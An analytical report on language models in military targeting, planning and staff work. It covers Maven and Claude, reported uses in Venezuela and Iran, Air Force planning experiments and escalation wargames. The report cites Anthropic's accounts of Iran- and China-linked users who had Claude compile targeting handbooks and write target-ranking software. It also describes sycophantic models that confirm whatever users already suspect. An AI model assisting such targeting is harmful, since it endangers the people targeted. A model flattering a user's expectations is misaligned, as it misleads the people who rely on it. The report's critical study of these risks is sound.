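The best-known evidence for Maven's value compares two targeting cells, the teams that find targets and arrange strikes on them. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with a cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American military history. Taken at face value, the comparison implies a hundredfold reduction in staff.

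Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study examined how the Army and its suppliers had built the system, and deliberately left out technical details because forces were still using the system. It gave no breakdown of what "performance" included. The corps practised with simulations and then with live rounds against practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war, with an enemy trying to hide and civilians nearby. Company engineers also worked beside the corps's soldiers, and a full comparison of labour would need to count them.

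The study appeared in August 2024, three months before Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks. The version of Maven that Probasco describes combined sensor data, computer vision and workflow software. The gains behind the figure of 20 people came from that system, so the figure is not evidence for the effect of language models such as Claude or ChatGPT.

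Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. In a cell of 20 working at that rate, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, assuming each decision needed only one person. Software could do much of the preparation beforehand, but that is very little time to open the original reports.

### The language models inside Maven

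Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. On classified networks, the model was at first Claude. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools built on the platform. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides AI assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process that depends on a large body of written policy.

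Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described more ambitious uses to Manson. He said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and could also find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. In March 2026 Palantir described a similar arrangement, in which an outside company's detector sent its results to Maven and users asked an agent about them in plain language.

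Batir worked on the programme and Palantir sells the product. Neither account gives an error rate. Looking for patterns over time could make false alarms more persuasive. If a detector mislabels the same farm shed every morning, a language model may report regular activity at a military site.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would make it 50 times faster overall. No published test supports either figure, and the NGA had produced Maven's computer-vision models. CSIS also claims that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing, so the claim about quality remains unproven.

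In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved from Claude to other models "months ago", Vincent reported. He said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in court against each other at the time, and Michael offered no test results.

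### The operation against Maduro

American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the Defense Department, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately respond to its questions (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

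According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), Axios then reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about how the military had used Claude to help plan and carry out the raid. In its public response, quoted in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the story, but said that any use of Claude had to comply with its usage policies.

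The claim therefore rests on unnamed sources. It is plausible, because Claude was already available on classified networks, but the reports leave Claude's role very unclear. "Help plan" could mean that it summarised reports about the guards' routines or that it tidied the wording of a briefing. The reports do not establish that Claude chose a target or guided troops, or that the Maven Smart System was involved. CSIS says only that Claude was used through a Palantir system, without specifying which one.

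### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials have confirmed using AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" were helping staff sift through data in seconds. DefenseScoop quoted him saying that people would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". He repeated in April that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

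His spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI supported the first screening of incoming data, which freed human analysts for higher-level analysis and verification, according to Jewish World Review. Neither officer named a model in these statements. Screening could mean using a detector on drone video, a language model on intercepts, or both.

The evidence about Claude is weaker, although several accounts say the US military used it. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". A source told Reuters that the Pentagon had used Claude in the attack on Iran, but Reuters could not determine how (*Iran*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The attack came a day after the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain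 risk. The military was still using Claude on 4 March, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026).

Many later articles repeat these reports, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), for example, concluded that staff had "likely" reached Claude through Palantir's platforms. This was an inference by outside analysts, though a good one. Michael's later on-the-record statement that Maven had moved to other models supports it by confirming that Maven had been using Claude. Central Command used Maven, so someone there probably used Claude during the first days of the war. But Michael's statement does not show which tasks Claude did or whether its output affected a particular strike.

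"Target identification" could mean either finding every report that mentions a building or proposing that building for attack. The source who spoke to CBS News described the first kind of work.

Several similar figures from the war measure different things. The official figures come from Central Command, as reported by DefenseScoop and Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave CBS News another figure.

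| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets hit | Central Command, in Bloomberg | Officially confirmed |
| More than 2,000 by 5 March | Targets hit | Central Command, in Bloomberg | Officially confirmed |
| More than 5,500 by 11 March | Targets hit | Admiral Cooper, in DefenseScoop | Officially confirmed |
| Roughly 1,000 a day | Potential targets processed, with most of them struck | Mark Montgomery, in CBS News | Outside expert's estimate |
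| Roughly 1,000 on the first day | Targets that Claude, within Maven, suggested | Earlier press reports, in The Decoder | Reported, not officially confirmed |

Montgomery's estimate of the pace of strikes fits the official counts fairly well. Between 5 and 11 March the total rose by about 3,500, or some 580 a day, which is a little over half of 1,000. The counts do not show whether AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis, as he also claimed.

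The claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day needs more caution. Maven also contains detectors, databases and a recommendation algorithm, any of which might have brought a site to an officer's attention. Central Command had also reviewed targets before the war, so some of the sites it hit on the first day may already have been on its lists. The number of strikes that day therefore does not measure how many new targets any software found.

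The campaign's speed is also hard to compare with that of earlier ones. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Bloomberg reported that Cooper described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. CSIS and Cooper may be measuring different things, but if Cooper's comparison is even roughly right, American forces could hit targets at about half this pace long before Maven existed. They may have needed many more people to do it, in which case the software's contribution would be easiest to see in the reduced staffing.

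American officials see Maven's speed as an advantage because it lets them strike Iranian forces again before those forces recover, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The association worries that the same speed could leave too little time for human oversight. Cooper's assurance that people made the final decisions does not resolve this concern because it omits how long they had and what they read.

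Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, similarly said that AI-assisted intelligence now allows missions that would have been impossible a few years ago. He cited the April rescue of an F-15 pilot behind enemy lines, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He did not identify a language model or separate its contribution from that of better sensors and coordination. Bradley also warned that staff will find it harder to trust their data as enemies use AI agents to get into intelligence systems and alter their contents.

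### Israel's Arabic-language model

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources. The model was meant to understand spoken Arabic dialects and answer questions about people under surveillance. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had since put it into service.

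Training a model on intercepts should help it interpret slang that a general-purpose model misreads, such as a driver's reference to "long ones", but it is a poor way to store facts about people. A model trained on millions of conversations may attribute one man's words to his cousin, and its answer will not show which call it came from. Retrieving the original calls would let an analyst check the answer against them.

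### Foreign users of commercial models

People working for other governments can also use the commercial versions of these models, often by hiding where they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude collect and analyse public information and develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The user built software with Claude's help to track naval positions and compiled what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. These listed names of American personnel taken from captions of public military photographs, ship and aircraft identifiers, and websites that exposed naval movements. The user also had Claude compile known security flaws in equipment used aboard ships.

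None of this material was secret. Claude gathered and organised it, which corresponds to the search, summary and joining steps of an official intelligence staff's work. Anthropic banned the account and informed government authorities. It has not said whether anyone used the handbooks in an attack. Anthropic is the only source for the case and has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, although publishing the case also meant disclosing that its own model had helped an adversary.

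A user in China had Claude help write targeting software. Its modules, about 16 in all, modelled an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts and ranked them by value and vulnerability. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, but did not report that any unit had used the software.

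In this case, the user had Claude write code, and the finished modules could rank targets without Claude. The user had also connected the suite to a separate model on an internal network, so banning the account ended Claude's help but left the software working.

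## Planning, war games, logistics and staff work

Military planners decide what a force should do over the coming hours, weeks or months. Decision-support software has helped them since the 1970s. Wood and colleagues note that the software of that decade relied heavily on intricate decision trees. A language model can now draft a whole course of action from a planner's written request.

### From a commander's intent to a plan

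A planner gives the model the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve and why. She adds constraints, such as a deadline or a town that aircraft must not fly over, and facts about friendly forces, supplies, terrain and the enemy. The software may also retrieve passages of doctrine. The model then writes several candidate plans, and she can ask it to change one or propose another.

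Palantir has demonstrated the use of Claude for military planning. In one example from NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, an analyst asked which enemy unit might be present, and the chatbot suggested an armoured battalion. When the analyst asked for courses of action, it offered an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. After a commander chose one, the software planned troop routes and assigned equipment to jam enemy communications. Because this was a supplier's demonstration, it is evidence of what the product is meant to do but little evidence of how good the plans are.

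A plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out. Suppose a commander wants three helicopters to drop a repair team at a radio mast tonight, circle for 20 minutes while the team works, and bring it home. Each helicopter carries fuel for 150 minutes and must land with 30 minutes' worth left. An enemy radar covers the direct route. A language model proposes that the helicopters fly up the southern valley, which hides them from the radar, circle behind a ridge during the repair, and return the same way.

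The valley route is 260 km each way. At 240 km/h, each leg takes 65 minutes, so the round trip takes 150 minutes with the 20-minute wait, and the helicopters would get home with empty tanks. The direct route is 180 km each way, which cuts the total to 110 minutes and meets the fuel rule, but it takes them past the radar. The staff might need a different plan, with a refuelling point in the valley and the trucks and guards to run it.

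Every figure was in the prompt, but a language model without other software can describe the route, the speed and the fuel correctly without adding up the minutes. A better product would have the model send the route to a flight-planning program and use the result. Someone would still have to connect that program and enter the rule about fuel reserves.

The staff therefore check each candidate plan. Operations officers check whether the force has the aircraft, people and range to carry it out. Logisticians check the supplies, and planners check the timing, including whether two units need the same road at once. A military lawyer considers whether the targets and methods are lawful. Under US doctrine, candidate plans should also differ significantly from one another, so five versions of the valley route would count as one option.

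### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force held three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, software teams built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Officials have not said which tools used language models, though their remarks about hallucinations suggest that some did. Breaking Defense reported that, after the first experiment, officials claimed the tools had tripled the number of "valid solutions" and that machine errors were on par with human ones.

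DASH-2, in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

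The general quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gave the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A planner would need to know how that weapon works to notice the mistake. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

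The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gave a more positive account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as humans. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible, since the human plans may have contained just as many errors.

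Checking removes much of the speed advantage. If an expert needs two minutes to check each plan, ten machine plans take about 20 minutes from request to checked result, and three human plans take 22. The advantage per plan falls from 400-fold to less than fourfold. If 70 per cent of both sets are valid, the staff still gain, with seven usable plans instead of two. But two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes each, one expert would need 200 hours to check 6,000 of them, though many were probably small variations on each other.

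In September, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a Navy vessel adrift. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human teams'. Henley also reported that AI tools could produce courses of action in under a minute, while the human teams typically took about 19 minutes.

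The Air Force scored the plans itself. According to Richards and Arrington (2026) in *The Machine Staff*, the standard was essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the graders or gives their criteria, and it is unclear whether the graders knew which plans came from a machine. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The Air Force did not give the other tools' results, which would show whether 97 per cent was normal or exceptional.

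Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and given them an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that spanned several kinds of warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the written material into a form its software could use, which a headquarters in a war would rarely have time to do.

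DASH-3 also left out most weather. Because of limits in the simulation, people had to announce effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The general had used cloud as the example of what went wrong in DASH-2, so the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of error. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Air Force did include weather, weapon shortages and base closures in a larger event later that year.

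Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her estimate is probably a better guide to their use than the 97 per cent figure. An experienced planner can finish such a solution quickly if she can identify what is wrong with it.

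In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools. One sorted incoming information, another matched weapons or other capabilities to the situation, and a third generated courses of action. A captain said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data. In a chain like this, if the first tool mislabels something, the later tools can produce an otherwise valid plan against the wrong target.

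The measurements have become more systematic. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another 2026 experiment, in which laboratory software compared runs using the companies' tools with baseline runs and showed the results immediately, but it gives no viability figures.

### Thunderforge and campaign planning

Thunderforge is a programme for planning whole campaigns, whereas the DASH tools dealt with problems that battle managers must solve in minutes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave the prototype contract to Scale AI. Scale's partners were Anduril, which makes software that combines sensor data, and Microsoft, which supplied language models. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first users would be US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The planned uses included campaign development,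 theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, according to Defense One (2025), and the value of the contract was not public.

Indo-Pacific Command planned to use its Thunderforge work in the second half of its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), an official there said it was the first time the command had used online AI tools in this way.

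Scale's most ambitious idea is to test plans by simulation. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, published on the company's site, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that conventional plans take two years to write and are often obsolete once printed. They wrote that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and courses of action. Ten months after the award, the company was still describing this as a future capability.

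*Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that Scale AI was running by autumn 2026 to promote an e-book, claims that AI agents shorten strategic and operational planning by 36 per cent. *Media Monitor* (2026), an aggregator's summary of material carried by Breaking Defense, attributes the figure to tests by "a leading defense research organization". Planning teams reportedly finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality.

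A test with control groups would be better evidence than anything published from DASH. But neither page gives the name of the research organisation, the number of teams, who judged quality or the standard they used. Mission analysis, in which the staff work out what the task requires, is also only an early stage of planning. If it takes a quarter of the total time, cutting that time by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by 9 per cent. Until the study is public, the 36 per cent is best treated as a supplier's claim.

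US Space Command tried a less automated approach in November 2025, when more than 70 leaders met to work on the command's 2026 campaign order. Participants first collected doctrine and manuals for the AI tools to draw on. Four teams then used three tools, switching on the second day to compare them, and staff verified the outputs. An official called the process "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). Switching tools is an easy way to discover that an answer depends on the model. The published account doesn't include an error count or measure of time saved.

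The Air Force also wants AI in the war games that test its plans. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which agents would represent "every entity" and play against each other or against people. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who leads the service's studies and analysis work, said the Air Force planned to use the same tools for the American side and the enemy (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested that agents with the personalities of commanders might help simulate the confusion of war.

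Niewood also warned that adversaries may think differently, which is a serious difficulty for his own proposal. If the same model writes the American plan and plays the enemy, an attack that the model fails to generate will be missing from both sides. The plan would then win the war game because the simulated enemy never tried that attack. Human opponents, or at least a different model, would be a stronger test.

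### Models as decision-makers in simulated crises

Researchers have also let language models play governments in a crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) put off-the-shelf models in charge of eight invented nations and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions.

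In a 2025 benchmark from Scale AI, models answered questions about escalation, alliances and intervention in 400 scenarios written by experts. This resembles asking a model for advice, but each scenario ended after one answer.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's method to measure legal risk. Six anonymous nations, all run by the same model, faced an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every nation picked three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another prompt then summarised what had happened and started the next turn. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, with ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

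Half of the options on the menu were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks. The figure was 5 casualties for a bridge and 221 for a residential city.

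| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with any civilian strike | Two-thirds | About a third | One-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. GPT-4o and Gemini were both significantly less likely than Llama to strike any civilian site, but in the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Drinkall concludes that a military choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The results support this conclusion for the three models tested, but developers have since replaced all of them.

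Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices in a run, so civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of Llama's choices and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's. But runs with any civilian strike averaged about five with every model, so the models differed mainly in how often such runs occurred and much less in how many strikes each contained. Retaliation might explain this pattern, since every nation received a log of earlier moves, but the totals alone cannot prove it.

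Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and the casualty values are rough. There was no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often officers given the same options would have chosen the same strikes. The legal categories are also crude. A commercial airport can become a lawful target if an air force operates from it, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent argument for a refugee camp.

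These simulations are even weaker evidence of how often a model that advises a staff would cause an unlawful strike, because in the simulation an action takes effect as soon as the model picks it, while in a headquarters a planner reads the proposal, a lawyer reviews it and a commander decides. They are most likely to stop errors such as a proposal to bomb a refugee camp.

The dual-use strikes are more relevant to advisory work. All three models chose them about 15 to 17 times per run, and a lawyer cannot reject a power station as a target without further assessment. Someone has to estimate the military advantage and civilian harm in each case, so a model that keeps proposing such targets adds work for staff who may already be short of time. Expected casualties also rose over the course of a run, which gives planners a reason to be wary of long conversations in which each new option builds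 on earlier ones. A test with real planners would be needed to show whether the same increase occurs in their work.

Another possible measure is how often models refuse unlawful orders. Mavi and colleagues (2025), whose work Drinkall discusses, tested this with targeting orders. Drinkall points out that a model could refuse every blatantly illegal order and still favour the most harmful of the options whose legality is arguable.

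### Logistics, routine writing and cyber work

An ordinary optimisation program is better than a language model at calculating how many lorries a brigade needs. A language model can help with related writing tasks, such as turning units' free-text requests into a standard form or explaining why a delivery has moved. There is little public evidence that language models save time in military logistics.

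Air Force flight testers use the AI Flight Test Assistant, which began as a generator of test documents and now lets staff build their own automated workflows. Teams can upload their own documents for it to draw on. Eglin Air Force Base's *From weeks to minutes* emphasizes the tool's speed, but a full measure of that speed would have to include the time engineers spend correcting the drafts.

One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it partly reflects how little the official could do on GenAI.mil, which had no access to the official's inbox.

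In defensive cyber work, a model can summarise alerts, explain suspicious code or draft an incident report. Few numbers on cyber work are public, and one of them is the saving that Captain Hetrick of the GenAI Task Force claimed for one workflow.

### How a routine draft reaches a commander

People reasonably check a maintenance summary less carefully than a strike plan. But planners use maintenance summaries to write strike plans.

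Suppose the maintenance log for the three helicopters in the earlier example shows that one is cleared only for daylight flights. A clerk asks a model for a weekly summary, and it writes "three helicopters serviceable", which is true and harmless in a weekly report. An officer copies the line into the aviation section's running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of what the section can do. A planner then pastes the estimate into a prompt, and the model proposes a night mission with all three helicopters.

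The staff can check that plan's fuel, timing and legality without finding the error, because they are working from the wrong number of aircraft. The planner sees a line from an official staff document, with no sign that a model wrote it or that the log contained a restriction. To catch the error, somebody has to go back to the log or happen to remember the restriction.

The Palantir demonstration has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the "armoured battalion" were really a column of recovery trucks, every option the chatbot then offered would be based on a misidentification.

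As with Maven, faster software gives people fewer chances to notice errors. Agent Network, the battle-management project in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, launched in June. Richards and Arrington write that it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. An outdated entry in one of those systems could therefore affect an option before anyone has reread the entry.

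Richards and Arrington think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, starting with running estimates. They would largely keep the people who coordinate that information and are accountable for it. Smaller headquarters are easier to move and hide, which is a good reason to try. But the clerk or junior officer who remembers the restriction on the third helicopter probably works in the part they want to shrink. Richards and Arrington accept that cutting too much expertise and redundancy would make a headquarters less resilient. They propose that the Pentagon first test a smaller, AI-enabled staff in one headquarters. The organisers could plant a few errors, such as a missing restriction, in routine documents and count how many reach the commander.

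## Why people accept wrong outputs

The officer who copied "three helicopters serviceable" out of a weekly summary could have checked the maintenance log first, but she had other work to do, such summaries were usually right, and nothing about the line looked odd. Whether copying it unchecked was sensible depends on how likely the line was to be wrong, how much harm an error could do, and how long the log would have taken to read.

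### When checking pays

Checking an output is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, and C is the loss from checking, including any delay. The formula applies when a check finds every error. If it finds only a share d of them, the left side becomes p × d × L, so a hurried check is worth less than a careful one.

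Suppose a model fills in the grid references on supply requests and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Each error sends a convoy to the wrong place and wastes 40 hours of its crews' time. The expected loss per request is 0.02 × 40 hours, or 48 minutes, so a ten-minute check is worthwhile. But if 12 drivers have to wait while the clerk checks, the check takes up 130 minutes of people's time, including the clerk's, and on these figures the clerk should send the request unchecked. On a leave form with the same error rate, where a mistake takes an hour to fix, the expected loss is about a minute.

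Staff rarely do this arithmetic and instead judge the quantities by feel. They often cannot know L. For example, a wrong number in a running estimate does almost no harm until a planner uses it to plan a night mission.

Commanders can choose tasks for which the sum is favorable. The chief technology officer of US Central Command described AI's performance as "still quite up and down", according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* (2023). Potomac Officers Club reported that she thought the command could use AI where it was likely to work (a low p) or where people could easily detect a failure (a low C).

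### How people misjudge the odds and the cost

A record of correct answers lowers a user's estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, and up to a point it should. But a short record is weak evidence. A model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting 50 answers in a row right, and one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has a chance of about 8 per cent.

Every error that nobody notices also counts as a success in the model's record, so the record seems to improve as users check less. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about at once.

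Time pressure raises C, and some of the increase is real. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, recalled that intercepts in Iraq once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed them to find targets. In that time, a target could move to another city. A redesigned system cut the delay to about a minute, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*.

Pressure also makes C seem larger than it is. Everyone in the room notices a delay at once, whereas a wrong strike may be discovered weeks later and somewhere else. Faster software can make an unchanged check look like an unnecessary obstruction. If staff spend ten hours gathering reports and half an hour checking them, the check takes up 5 per cent of the total time. If software gathers the reports in 30 seconds, the same check takes up 98 per cent.

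Fluent prose makes a reader think a document is less likely to contain errors. In a hurried human draft, clumsy wording or a misspelled village name may prompt her to check more carefully, but a language model's false sentences contain no such clues. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, describes an experiment in which non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise (Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*).

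Each staff officer specializes in only a few subjects. Okumura points out that users can do little to judge a model's advice on a subject they have no way to check. A logistics officer who would immediately spot a wrong fuel figure may accept an equally wrong claim about tribal politics.

### More output with the same reviewers

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of volume. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review a model's outputs, 5 per cent of which are wrong, and the number of outputs rises from 200 a week to 1,000.

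| Illustration | 200 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 50 |
| Review time per output | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Errors caught | 6 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 40 |

Output rises fivefold, but missed errors rise tenfold, from four to 40. If the reviewers had kept catching 60 per cent of errors, they would have missed 20, so half of the 40 missed errors result from the hurry. A chief of staff who counted only corrections would see them rise from six to ten and might conclude that the reviewers were doing better.

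To keep missed errors at four, the team would have to catch 92 per cent of the errors in a fifth of the time, or the model's error rate would have to fall from 5 to 0.5 per cent. The drop from 60 to 20 per cent is an assumption, and a real team might do better or worse. Critics at the September hearing in Washington warned of this kind of problem, saying that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

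### Asking for agreement

Language models can also mislead users who ask only for evidence that supports what they already suspect. Andrew Moore, formerly director of AI at Google Cloud, became Central Command's first AI adviser in 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). In a later interview, he described a soldier who suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. The soldier asks an AI system for evidence to prove the idea rather than testing it. Within seconds he has 15,000 apparent confirmations, even though the house may be the wrong one.

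This version of the example comes second-hand from YJC's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, an article on an Iranian news site openly hostile to the US military. Moore was describing a hypothetical case.

A camera that photographs the street every five minutes would take about 15,000 pictures of a parked pickup in 52 days, so the system would not have to invent anything. YJC similarly says that many of the confirmations might be based on one original source.

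Even the first picture might be weak evidence. Suppose a district has 1,000 houses and fighters use ten of them. A black pickup stands outside three of those ten and outside 99 of the other 990. A house with a black pickup outside then has only about a 3 per cent chance of being one that fighters use, and the other 14,999 pictures of the same pickup don't change that.

Retrieval can make the problem worse, because a question about a pickup truck and military activity tends to return passages about pickups and military activity. A note that a plumber owns the truck may rank too low to be included in the prompt.

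Training on people's ratings can have a similar effect, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations. This may partly explain why models agree with users too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Okumura tested a related effect on four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six scenarios described a correlation between a company's use of generative AI and some result, without enough evidence to show causation. When prompted for academic scrutiny, each model gave a properly cautious answer in at least 55 of 60 trials. When prompted for practical advice, each did so in only 4 to 11 of 60. Only one of the 200 practical answers to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale was cautious.

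A headquarters would do the equivalent by asking "How should we respond to the supply convoys that cause these attacks?" before anyone has established that the convoys cause them. Okumura used business scenarios and no human participants, so the experiment does not show how often headquarters staff would accept the resulting advice.

A one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the caution back in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Okumura concludes that the models could express caution but did not do so at first. That is plausible, but the request also hinted at the answer the user wanted. Since caution was correct in all six scenarios, the experiment cannot show whether the same request would have made the models abandon a sound conclusion.

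### How a draft loses its sources

Provenance is the record of where each statement came from and how it changed along the way. For the intercepted call about "the long ones", a model suggests in a chat window that the driver may mean rockets, but that pipes are also possible. The analyst copies only the part about rockets into her notes. She then asks the model to turn the notes into a standard report, and it writes "Driver discussed delivery of rockets to warehouse." The report gets a serial number, which another headquarters cites in its own report.

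Readers of the second report do not know that a chatbot interpreted the slang, so they estimate the probability of an error, p, from their experience with official reports. If official reports are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the model misreads slang 20 per cent of the time, these readers underestimate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

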